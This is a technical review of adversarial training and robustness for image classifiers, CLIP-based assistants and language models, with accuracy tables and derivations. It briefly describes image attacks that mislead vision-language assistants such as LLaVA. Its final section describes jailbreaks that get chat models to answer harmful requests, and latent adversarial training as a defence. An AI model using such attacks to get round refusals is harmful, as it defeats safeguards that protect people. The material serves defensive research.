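They also built attacks that stay on the surface by changing the settings that generate an image, such as a letter's rotation. For real images, they used a generative model for each class. These attacks made recognizable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

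Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-surface adversarial example is a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, so resisting these attacks is the same as generalizing well. When they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the test error and the success rate of on-surface attacks fell together. Training on these adversarial examples also lowered the test error, especially when data was scarce. This may also explain why training on rotated and shifted images improved clean accuracy for Raghunathan and colleagues.

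Without adversarial training, however, more data lowered the test error but barely changed how often ordinary adversarial examples succeeded. These attacks used a large max-norm radius of 0.3, so they may have succeeded too often for any loss of robustness to show. But Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations on photographs of faces, and again found that improving a given network's accuracy with more data didn't make it easier to attack.

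On the letters, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. That requirement is modest compared with the one in Prach and Lampert's theorem, but the theorem concerns robust accuracy rather than clean accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues also object to Tsipras and colleagues' example, arguing that the attack changes the true label. In clean data, an input whose weak features look like the attacked ones usually belongs to the other class, so by their definition the attacked input isn't an adversarial example. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since robust accuracy is normally measured against the original label, whatever the perturbation does.

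### When the classes overlap

Some classes have no gap between them. For example, a medical measurement may be equally common in healthy and sick people. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class problems of this kind. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error, with a classifier that has the lowest robust error at radius ε.

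Their measure of accuracy is geometric. It is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers label positive, which is the furthest that any point in one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that this distance is at most

- a constant times √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and
- a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth.

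As ε shrinks, the robust classifier therefore approaches the Bayes classifier. The proof assumes that data can occur everywhere and that the difference between the two classes' densities grows steadily with distance from the boundary. It also allows any classifier, not just those a particular network can represent.

A one-dimensional example shows how robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes have inputs between 0 and 2. Negative examples are spread evenly, while positive ones become steadily more common towards 2. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at 1, where the classes are equally likely. The best robust classifier at radius 0.1 puts its boundary at 0.9.

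Moving the boundary raises the clean error only from 37.5% to 37.6%, because the two classes are almost equally common between 0.9 and 1. The robust classifier is close to the best possible one, and here that small geometric distance means it loses little clean accuracy. But neither classifier is very accurate, and the robust classifier's robust error is higher than its clean error, at 42.5%.

The theorem guarantees much less for images because, in the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and multiplying that by the usual radius of 0.031 gives about 95. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so the bound is probably too loose to be informative at that radius.

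Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of input values. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, this result describes a classifier that training may not be able to find.

### Smoothness and noisy labels

Networks often fit their training data perfectly, including any wrong labels. The "law of robustness" describes what it takes to do this smoothly. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds on two versions of the law. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, for certain data distributions, a smooth function needs on the order of n × d parameters to fit n noisy examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million parameters, although the distributions in the theorem may not resemble photographs. The law is consistent with the result on handwritten digits,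 where a larger network avoided the loss of clean accuracy.

The other version, by Wu and colleagues, applies to any bounded data distribution. In this version, the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits the noise must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), however many parameters the function has.

More and colleagues connect this law to the gap between robust error on training data and robust error on new data. They use squared error and assume that the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's clean training error is R, its Lipschitz constant is L and the perturbation radius is ρ, then

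$$\text{robust gap} \ge \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

Suppose σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1. An attacker can move the output by at most 0.2, so the robust training error is at most (0.1 + 0.2)² = 0.09. No model can predict random noise in new labels, so the robust error on new data is at least 0.25. The gap is therefore at least 0.16.

More and colleagues then use the fact that very smooth functions can't have a large gap when there is a lot of training data. A model that fits the noise must therefore become steeper as the training set grows, and they obtain the same n^(1/d) rate as before. When they consider only functions with a small robust error, the minimum Lipschitz constant also depends on the perturbation radius. They don't test either result experimentally.

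Under the n^(1/d) rate, the required steepness hardly grows with the amount of data when inputs are high-dimensional. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 input values, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. If the images effectively varied in only ten dimensions, it would be about 3.

The result also depends on noise in the labels. If σ² is zero, the lower bound on the gap is never positive, so the argument places no limit on smoothness. The conflict is between smoothness and memorizing random errors in the training labels, and memorizing those errors doesn't help a classifier label new images correctly.

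## How much clean accuracy does robust training cost in practice?

On CIFAR-10, the best robust classifiers now label clean images almost as accurately as ordinary networks of similar design. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and wider still against the most accurate ordinary classifiers of any kind. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists each network's clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known attack has produced. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table combines these two sources, with the CIFAR entries as they stood in April 2026:

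| Dataset and max-norm radius | Leading robust network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary network of similar design | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 96.00% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 80.75% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 83.12% | 91.00% |

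The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width, and Swin-L is a large Swin Transformer. The CIFAR networks also trained on artificial images, 300 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100.

The robust networks have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of similar design, by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 on ImageNet. These comparisons are rough and probably understate the gaps. For both CIFAR datasets, the ordinary network is a WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than the robust networks and wasn't trained on artificial images. For ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy is the median for the ordinary counterparts of 30 robust networks, and an ordinary Swin-L would probably score higher. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same kind of Swin Transformer with and without robust training, the gap was seven points.

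The gaps to the best ordinary networks are 5.8, 20.9 and 12.2 points. This comparison has the opposite problem, because those networks have different designs and were often trained on far more data. The 91.00% on ImageNet is from CoCa, which also learns from image captions. CoCa is first on Bunzel's list of networks trained without extra data, but ImageNet has no captions, so they must have come from other data.

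Bunzel's robust accuracy for ImageNet may be slightly too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the added operation.

Averages over the whole leaderboard look worse. For networks with a published result for the same design under ordinary training, Bunzel found mean gaps in clean accuracy of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Including approximate matches raises the CIFAR-100 average to 17.5, but that figure appears to contain an error. One CIFAR-100 network with 75.13% clean accuracy is listed as 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which implies that the counterpart scored 95.34%, the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100.

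The averages also mix very different networks. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries have less than 2% robust accuracy, so their clean accuracies of 89% to 94% don't show how much clean accuracy a working defence loses. At the other extreme, a formally verified network has 44.73% clean accuracy. The leading networks are a better guide to the loss from robust training today, though the leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that its method achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD adversarial training and MART on two smaller networks.

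### Training on generated images

The largest improvement in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from artificial training images. A diffusion model makes such images by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model than earlier researchers had. The table shows results for WideResNet-70-16 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255:

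| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With 100 million from an older diffusion model (2021) | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| With 50 million from a newer diffusion model (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the same sequence raised clean accuracy from 60.86% to 75.22% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 42.67%.

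Their diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. Each batch used to train the classifier was four-fifths generated images and one-fifth real ones. The classifier was trained using TRADES with β = 5. An epoch still covered 50,000 images and took no longer than before, but the run lasted 2,000 epochs.

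Better generated images improved both clean and robust accuracy, even when the number of images stayed the same. WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy after 800 epochs with one million images from the older diffusion model, and 91.98% and 65.54% after only 400 epochs with one million from the newer model. Part of this gain may come from the labels, because the older model didn't generate images by class, so another network predicted their labels. The gain probably isn't due to chance, since five training runs of a smaller network differed by only about 0.15 points.

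This fits the finding that robust CIFAR-10 networks mainly struggle to generalize. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. The diffusion model's training data included no new photographs, so the benefit must come from the variations it produces on existing ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations also improved adversarial training.

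### Larger networks and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. For generated images of perfect quality, they modelled the loss as

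$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The experiments determine the other constants, and β here is an exponent, not the TRADES weight. Enlarging the network shrinks only the first term and adding images shrinks only the second, so it pays to increase both together.

By this measure, the 2023 network was too large for its amount of training data. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the 2023 network, with 267 million weights, reached 70.69%. WideResNet-94-16, the current leader, used more computation. Its robust accuracy is three points higher than the 2023 network's, but its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points higher.

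Greater scale also helps on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) trained a network with a billion weights on a billion images. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 62.12% for the best ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison.

However, Bartoldson and colleagues' formula limits what scale can achieve, because the term E remains however large N and D become. Its fitted value is about 0.5, which corresponds to roughly 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

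To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of them and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what the image showed. In 39% of these, most of the raters saw the same wrong object as the network. In the others, no object was clearly visible. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three raters, all from the team, are too few for a precise figure, but their judgments show that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see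 in images this small.

Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between classes don't contradict this, because they compare photographs with other photographs, whereas an attack can create an image that resembles a dog without matching any photograph of one. The altered image lies within 0.031 of the original cat photograph but at least 0.189 from every training image of another class. A classifier that labels images by their distance from the training images would still answer "cat" and count as robust. The 90% ceiling is therefore a prediction about this kind of training, not a mathematical limit, though a network could exceed it only by disagreeing with people about what some images show.

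### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to take a weighted average of the predictions of a robust network and an ordinary one. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 60% and the ordinary network 40%. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network wrongly predicts "dog" and gives "cat" a probability of only 0.4, while the ordinary network gives "cat" 0.98. The mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.63, so it classifies the photograph correctly.

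An attacker can drive the ordinary network's probability for "cat" to zero. With two classes, the mixture then stays correct only if the robust network gives "cat" more than 0.83. At 0.8, the mixture is wrong even though the robust network alone would be right. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers under attack and unsure of its mistakes on clean images.

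The leaderboard contains two mixtures of this type, each combining a WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary ResNet-152. The robust part appears to be the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 point under attack, without any further training. Adaptive smoothing, which adds a third network to control how the other two are mixed, loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy for a similar gain. Both methods run two large networks on every image. They reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, but neither matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers or keeps all the robust accuracy of its robust network.

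### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy on a large dataset if resisting attacks isn't the aim. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first confirmed the usual drop in clean accuracy. They trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network, only on ImageNet images that PGD had altered by up to 4/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

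They suspected that the network lost accuracy because clean and attacked images produce different statistics inside it. To test this, they trained on attacked images first and then switched to clean ones. This brought EfficientNet-B3's accuracy back to 81.5% and raised the larger EfficientNet-B7's to 84.8%, compared with 84.5% from ordinary training.

Their full method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image at once but keeps their statistics separate. Many networks use batch normalization, which subtracts the average of each internal feature over a batch of images and divides by its spread. If a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a shared average of 2 suits neither. AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalization layers. Each training step works as follows:

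1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalization layers.
2. Run the clean images through the main normalization layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones. All other layers are the same for both.
3. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to lower the total.

At test time, the auxiliary layers are removed and every image goes through the main ones. With AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.7 points above ordinary training, and a larger version reached 85.5%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. Xie and colleagues reported the best of several attack strengths for each network, so the smallest gains may partly reflect that choice. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), AdvProp takes about seven times as long as ordinary training when its attack has five steps and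 three times as long when it has one.

AdvProp improved accuracy more on difficult images. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for networks to classify, and by 4.8 points on images without their original textures. Its error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images fell by 6.5 points.

None of these tests involves an attacker who searches for the worst change to each image, so they don't measure robust accuracy. There is also reason to doubt that AdvProp networks resist strong attacks, because attacked images always go through the auxiliary layers during training, and those layers are removed from the finished network. AdvProp shows that learning from adversarial examples needn't reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that one network can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.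 It uses the true labels, as adversarial training does, but its goal is better accuracy on unattacked images, which is the usual goal of adversarial regularization.

### How the cost depends on the radius

Training for robustness to smaller perturbations reduces clean accuracy less. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16 against two types of attack, using 50 million generated images for each. Clean accuracy was 93.25% at a max-norm radius of 8/255 and 95.54% at a Euclidean radius of 128/255, where robust accuracy was 84.86%. A Euclidean change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 2.3 brightness steps, while the max-norm attack can move each value by eight.

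*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison of CLIP models in which only the training radius changes. CLIP is a vision-language model that learns to match images with their captions. It can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the classes in question, by choosing the class name that fits the image best. The paper tests two methods for making a trained CLIP model robust, TeCoA and FARE, which both continue its training on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA uses the class labels, while FARE works on the image features without labels and is therefore closer to adversarial regularization.

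| Method | Training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | none | 75.5% | not reported | 70.8% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% |

Doubling the training radius lowered TeCoA's clean ImageNet accuracy by 5.2 points and raised its robust accuracy by 6.8. For FARE, clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points and robust accuracy rose by 18.0.

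At 2/255, TeCoA scored higher than ordinary CLIP on clean ImageNet images, but only TeCoA had trained on ImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-A, which neither model trained on, the same TeCoA model scored less than half as much as ordinary CLIP, and doubling the radius lowered its accuracy by another 12.7 points. Clean accuracy on the training dataset can therefore greatly understate the accuracy lost on other datasets.

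### Robust vision-language models

Many AI assistants that answer questions about images process the images with CLIP, so an attack on CLIP can mislead the assistant. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such assistant, LLaVA, with an ordinary CLIP encoder. LLaVA's average score on four sets of questions about images fell from 54.55 to 12.48 under attack at radius 8/255.

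Adapting an existing CLIP model is the defence that takes the least training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) continues CLIP's original training task, matching images with captions, but attacks the images first. After training on 100,000 image-caption pairs from the web, a CLIP model averaged 56.07% clean accuracy across 14 datasets. AutoAttack with a radius of only 1/255 reduced this to 33.62%. When trained on ImageNet instead, the method did not improve on earlier ones.

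Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained a robust CLIP model from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. For each image, the attack searches for a change that makes the model match it with the wrong caption, and training teaches the model to choose the right one. To save computation, they began with small images and a two-step attack, then moved to larger images and up to four steps. They call the result ΔCLIP. In the table, all the accuracies are zero-shot:

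| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean | Sketches, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8% | not reported | 46.5% | 59.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 68.3% |

ΔCLIP gains 60 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and scores 1.8 points below OpenAI's CLIP on clean images. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the cost in clean performance as little or none. But ΔCLIP is larger than the two models it is compared with, and it trained on different data with additional machine-written captions. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, might well beat all three on clean images. Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't train one, so the cost of robustness at this scale remains unknown.

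ΔCLIP scores 31 points lower than OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A, but so does OpenCLIP, which had no robust training. Training data could therefore explain most of that gap, and it could also explain ΔCLIP's lead on sketches.

They also applied adversarial training to the complete assistant, LLaVA. They altered images to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word in its answer, then trained it to predict the right one. This made the assistant more robust, especially to strong attacks, when ΔCLIP was the image encoder. The same training with an ordinary CLIP encoder produced a model that didn't work at all.

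## What happens when the two methods are used on language models?

Researchers adopted adversarial regularization mainly to stop large pretrained language models from overfitting during fine-tuning, when training continues on labelled examples of one task, sometimes only a few thousand. The methods perturb word embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did with film reviews, and most are meant to improve accuracy on unperturbed text. Researchers now also use related methods to make chat models refuse harmful requests, which returns to adversarial training's original purpose of resisting attacks.

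### Four fine-tuning methods

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, restrained fine-tuning in two ways. The first is a penalty like VAT's, except that it adds the KL divergences in both directions. If a perturbation moves the probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40), the penalty is 0.226 + 0.311, or 0.537. The second is a limit on how far each update can move the model:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_{\tilde\theta_t}(x_i)\big)$$

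Here F is the ordinary loss plus the smoothness penalty, D is the two-way divergence, θ̃ₜ is a running average of the model's earlier weights, and μ sets how strict the update limit is. Unlike the penalty, this limit compares two versions of the model on the same input, so it helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining but doesn't directly make the model's predictions smooth.

SMART's attack takes one gradient step and can change each number in an embedding by at most 10⁻⁵, which is too little to turn one word's embedding into another's. For a text represented by 100,000 numbers, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most about 0.003. Miyato and colleagues used a length of 5 for film reviews, although their embeddings had a different scale.

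R3F drops the attack. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, add random noise z to the embeddings and minimize

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x),\,f(x+z)\big)$$

With one attack step, SMART needs two forward and two backward passes for each batch, and each further step adds one of each. R3F needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

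SALT keeps the attack but lets the model anticipate it. Most methods treat the perturbation as fixed when they update the weights, although different weights would have led to a different perturbation. Zuo and colleagues include this effect by differentiating through the steps of the attack. The gradient of the penalty ℓ then has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}$$

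Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 1, and the penalty is the squared change in its output. An attack starts with a perturbation of δ = 0.1 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which brings δ to 0.2 and gives a penalty of 0.04. Lowering the weight to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.032 if the perturbation stays at 0.2. But the same attack on the new model reaches only 0.181, which reduces the penalty further, to 0.027. SALT's gradient accounts for both reductions, so it favours lowering the weight more strongly than a gradient that treats the perturbation as fixed.

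By Danskin's theorem, the extra term would be unnecessary if the attack found the exact worst case, but an attack of one or two steps doesn't. Miyato and colleagues tried to include a similar term in 2015 but failed. Their approach involved an eigenvector calculation, which SALT avoids by differentiating the attack steps directly.

ARCH, by Zuo and colleagues, computes a perturbation for each text, reuses it for several epochs, and then replaces it with a weighted average of the old one and a new one. Most updates don't need a new perturbation, so training takes nearly as little compute as with R3F. On a collection of 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, ARCH took about 176 GPU hours and SMART took 576.

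Storing every perturbation for that collection would take about 100 gigabytes. To save space, ARCH can store perturbations for a small share of the sentences and build each of the others by averaging the perturbations of similar sentences. On a smaller German-English dataset, storing 1% was enough to keep the translation score high. Using randomly chosen sentences instead of similar ones lowered the score, so the perturbations contain information specific to the text.

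### Results on clean text

GLUE is a collection of English language tasks that includes judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average score on its development sets for BERT-base, a pretrained model with 110 million weights. It also gives BLEU scores for German-English translation with a separate model trained from scratch. FreeAT is a version of the "free" adversarial training described earlier.

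| Training method | GLUE average | German-English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.5 | 34.7 |
| Label-based adversarial training | not reported | 34.8 |
| FreeAT, label-based | 82.6 | 35.2 |
| R3F | 83.7 | 35.4 |
| SMART | 83.8 | 35.5 |
| ARCH | 84.5 | 36.1 |
| SALT | 84.5 | 36.8 |

In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model with 356 million weights, the label-free methods did best, but PGD training with true labels also matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all eight GLUE tasks. By contrast, PGD training had lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 by about eight points.

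The size of the perturbations is a likely reason for the difference, since language researchers choose a radius that helps on clean text. When Zuo and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.5 on German-English translation, SMART's BLEU score fell steadily, while SALT's stayed high over a wide range of radii. SALT also had a lower training loss than SMART on two GLUE tasks, which fits Zuo and colleagues' explanation that strong perturbations kept SMART from fitting the clean text.

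These comparisons have some weaknesses. Zuo and colleagues re-ran every baseline except SMART on GLUE, for which they used the figures from Jiang and colleagues. Jiang also co-wrote both later papers, so the table doesn't independently confirm any of the three methods. The GLUE figures are from development sets, and SALT's gain was smaller on the test sets, where the score rose from 80.0 to 82.0.

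About 87% of SMART's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE came from the four smallest of the eight tasks, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, which has about 2,500 examples, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, which has 393,000.

### Is smoothness the reason for the gains?

Jiang and colleagues tested the two parts of SMART separately on five GLUE tasks:

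| Fine-tuning method | RTE | MNLI | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Update limit only | 70.8 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 71.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Both | 71.2 | 85.6 | 86.6 |

Each part alone gives most of the improvement. The update limit gets within 0.4 points of the full method on RTE, even though it doesn't compare outputs on different inputs. The smoothness penalty matters more on MNLI, where it provides 0.9 of the 1.1 points gained.

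R3F's results are another reason to doubt that smoothness in the worst direction explains the gains. Worst-case perturbations had clearly beaten random noise on photographs and film reviews, but R3F, which uses random noise, scored only 0.1 points below SMART on GLUE. In six translation tests, it achieved about 85% of SMART's average improvement and did slightly better than SMART on one of them.

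Aghajanyan and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning damages the general-purpose representations a model learned in pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge sentiment, froze its internal layers and trained a simple classifier on top for each of six other tasks. Representations from R3F or a close variant worked best, followed by those from SMART and then those from ordinary fine-tuning. If they are right, the smoothness penalty and the update limit both help by keeping fine-tuning from changing the model too much.

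Some of the gain may also come from weak baselines. Aghajanyan and colleagues improved ordinary fine-tuning by training for longer and correcting a known problem in the optimizer. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, these changes raised RoBERTa-large's median score over ten runs from 84.4 to 89.1, and R3F raised it further to 91.2. More than two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came without a smoothness penalty.

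### Hard questions are not attacks

Zuo and colleagues tested robustness on Adversarial NLI. For each question, a model reads two passages and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *InfoBERT*, a 2020 paper on robust language models, reports that people wrote the questions over several rounds to make BERT and RoBERTa fail. The paper distinguishes this kind of dataset from attacks that replace words in an existing text.

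| Fine-tuning method | Adversarial NLI, test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.4% |
| R3F | 48.8% |
| SMART | 48.9% |
| ARCH | 49.2% |

The gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs. Random noise improved results almost as much as SMART's worst-case search. Zuo and colleagues conclude that reused or even random perturbations can make a model as robust as optimized ones can.

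But a score on Adversarial NLI doesn't measure robust accuracy, because no one takes the questions a model answers correctly and searches for small changes in wording that make it answer wrongly. A model may score higher because it understands difficult language better, and such changes could still fool it.

Attacks that alter a given text can be far more damaging. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that replaces a few words while trying to preserve the meaning. It reduced a BERT model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%. The experiments on Adversarial NLI did not test any of the four fine-tuning methods against such an attack.

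*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) provides a closer test. It covers five kinds of word change, two kinds of sentence change and four kinds of human-written example. BERT fine-tuned with SMART scored lower than BERT-large on ten of the eleven. If the SMART model was the smaller BERT-base, its size could explain part of the gap, but the comparison provides no evidence that SMART makes BERT resistant to altered text.

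The same benchmark compares RoBERTa models trained with SMART and with FreeLB, a method that trains on perturbed embeddings with true labels. SMART scored higher on all seven kinds of word and sentence change, by 2.4 to 12.2 points, but FreeLB scored higher on three of the four kinds of human-written adversarial examples, by as much as 33 points.

### Smoothing during pretraining

Liu and colleagues moved the smoothness penalty from fine-tuning to pretraining, where BERT learns by filling in missing words in ordinary text. Their method, ALUM, adds a VAT-style penalty to that task, with a weight of 10 and the same radius as SMART, 10⁻⁵.

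They found that the label-free penalty worked better than training on perturbed text with labels. The missing word is an unreliable label because other words may fit equally well. In "she poured the milk into the ___", the original word might be "glass", but "jug" would also make sense. Label-based adversarial training would penalize "jug" in the perturbed sentence too, while the label-free penalty only penalizes changes from the model's earlier predictions.

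"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" trained a BERT-base model on Wikipedia for one million steps, using ALUM for the second half. Because ALUM's penalty slows training, it also trained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, and Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the passage.

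| Test | Ordinary, 1 million steps | Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD, F1 score | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, F1 score | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial NLI, test accuracy | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |

ALUM beat the longer ordinary training on every test. Adversarial SQuAD is the best evidence here that ALUM helps with altered inputs, because each altered passage can be compared with its original. The misleading sentence lowered the score by 33.4 points for the longer-trained ordinary model and by 30.4 points for ALUM. ALUM's lead was therefore larger on the altered passages than on the originals, although both models still lost about a third of their score.

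Liu and colleagues also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-large. Further standard pretraining raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. On Adversarial NLI, they report an increase from 49.7% to 57.0%. These figures may overstate the gain, because Jiang and colleagues cite the same earlier paper but list RoBERTa's test accuracy as 53.7%, which would make the gain 3.3 points instead of 7.3.

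The ALUM paper presents its method as a possible way to reconcile accuracy with robustness, and cites the same two papers that *ARCH* later cited when it called the goals mutually exclusive. It suggests two reasons why both improved. First, pretraining uses unlabelled text, and unlabelled data also helped in robust self-training. Second, changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do, and Stutz and colleagues had found that realistic perturbations improve generalization.

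Liu and colleagues leave both ideas for later work. The experiments show that a smoothness penalty can raise scores on clean text and some altered text at the same time, but they don't include an attacker who searches for the worst change to each text.

### Training chat models to refuse

A jailbreak is text added to a harmful request to make a chat model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The added text serves the same purpose as a perturbation added to an image.

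Latent adversarial training applies the min-max objective to the model's internal numbers. For a harmful request x, a simple version is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{refusal}}\,\big|\,h(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

Here h(x) is the list of embeddings or hidden states that the model computes from the request. The inner search finds the small change to them that makes a refusal least likely, and training then makes the refusal more likely despite that change. This is adversarial training with "refuse" as the label. Training also needs another loss term for harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would minimize this loss but be useless.

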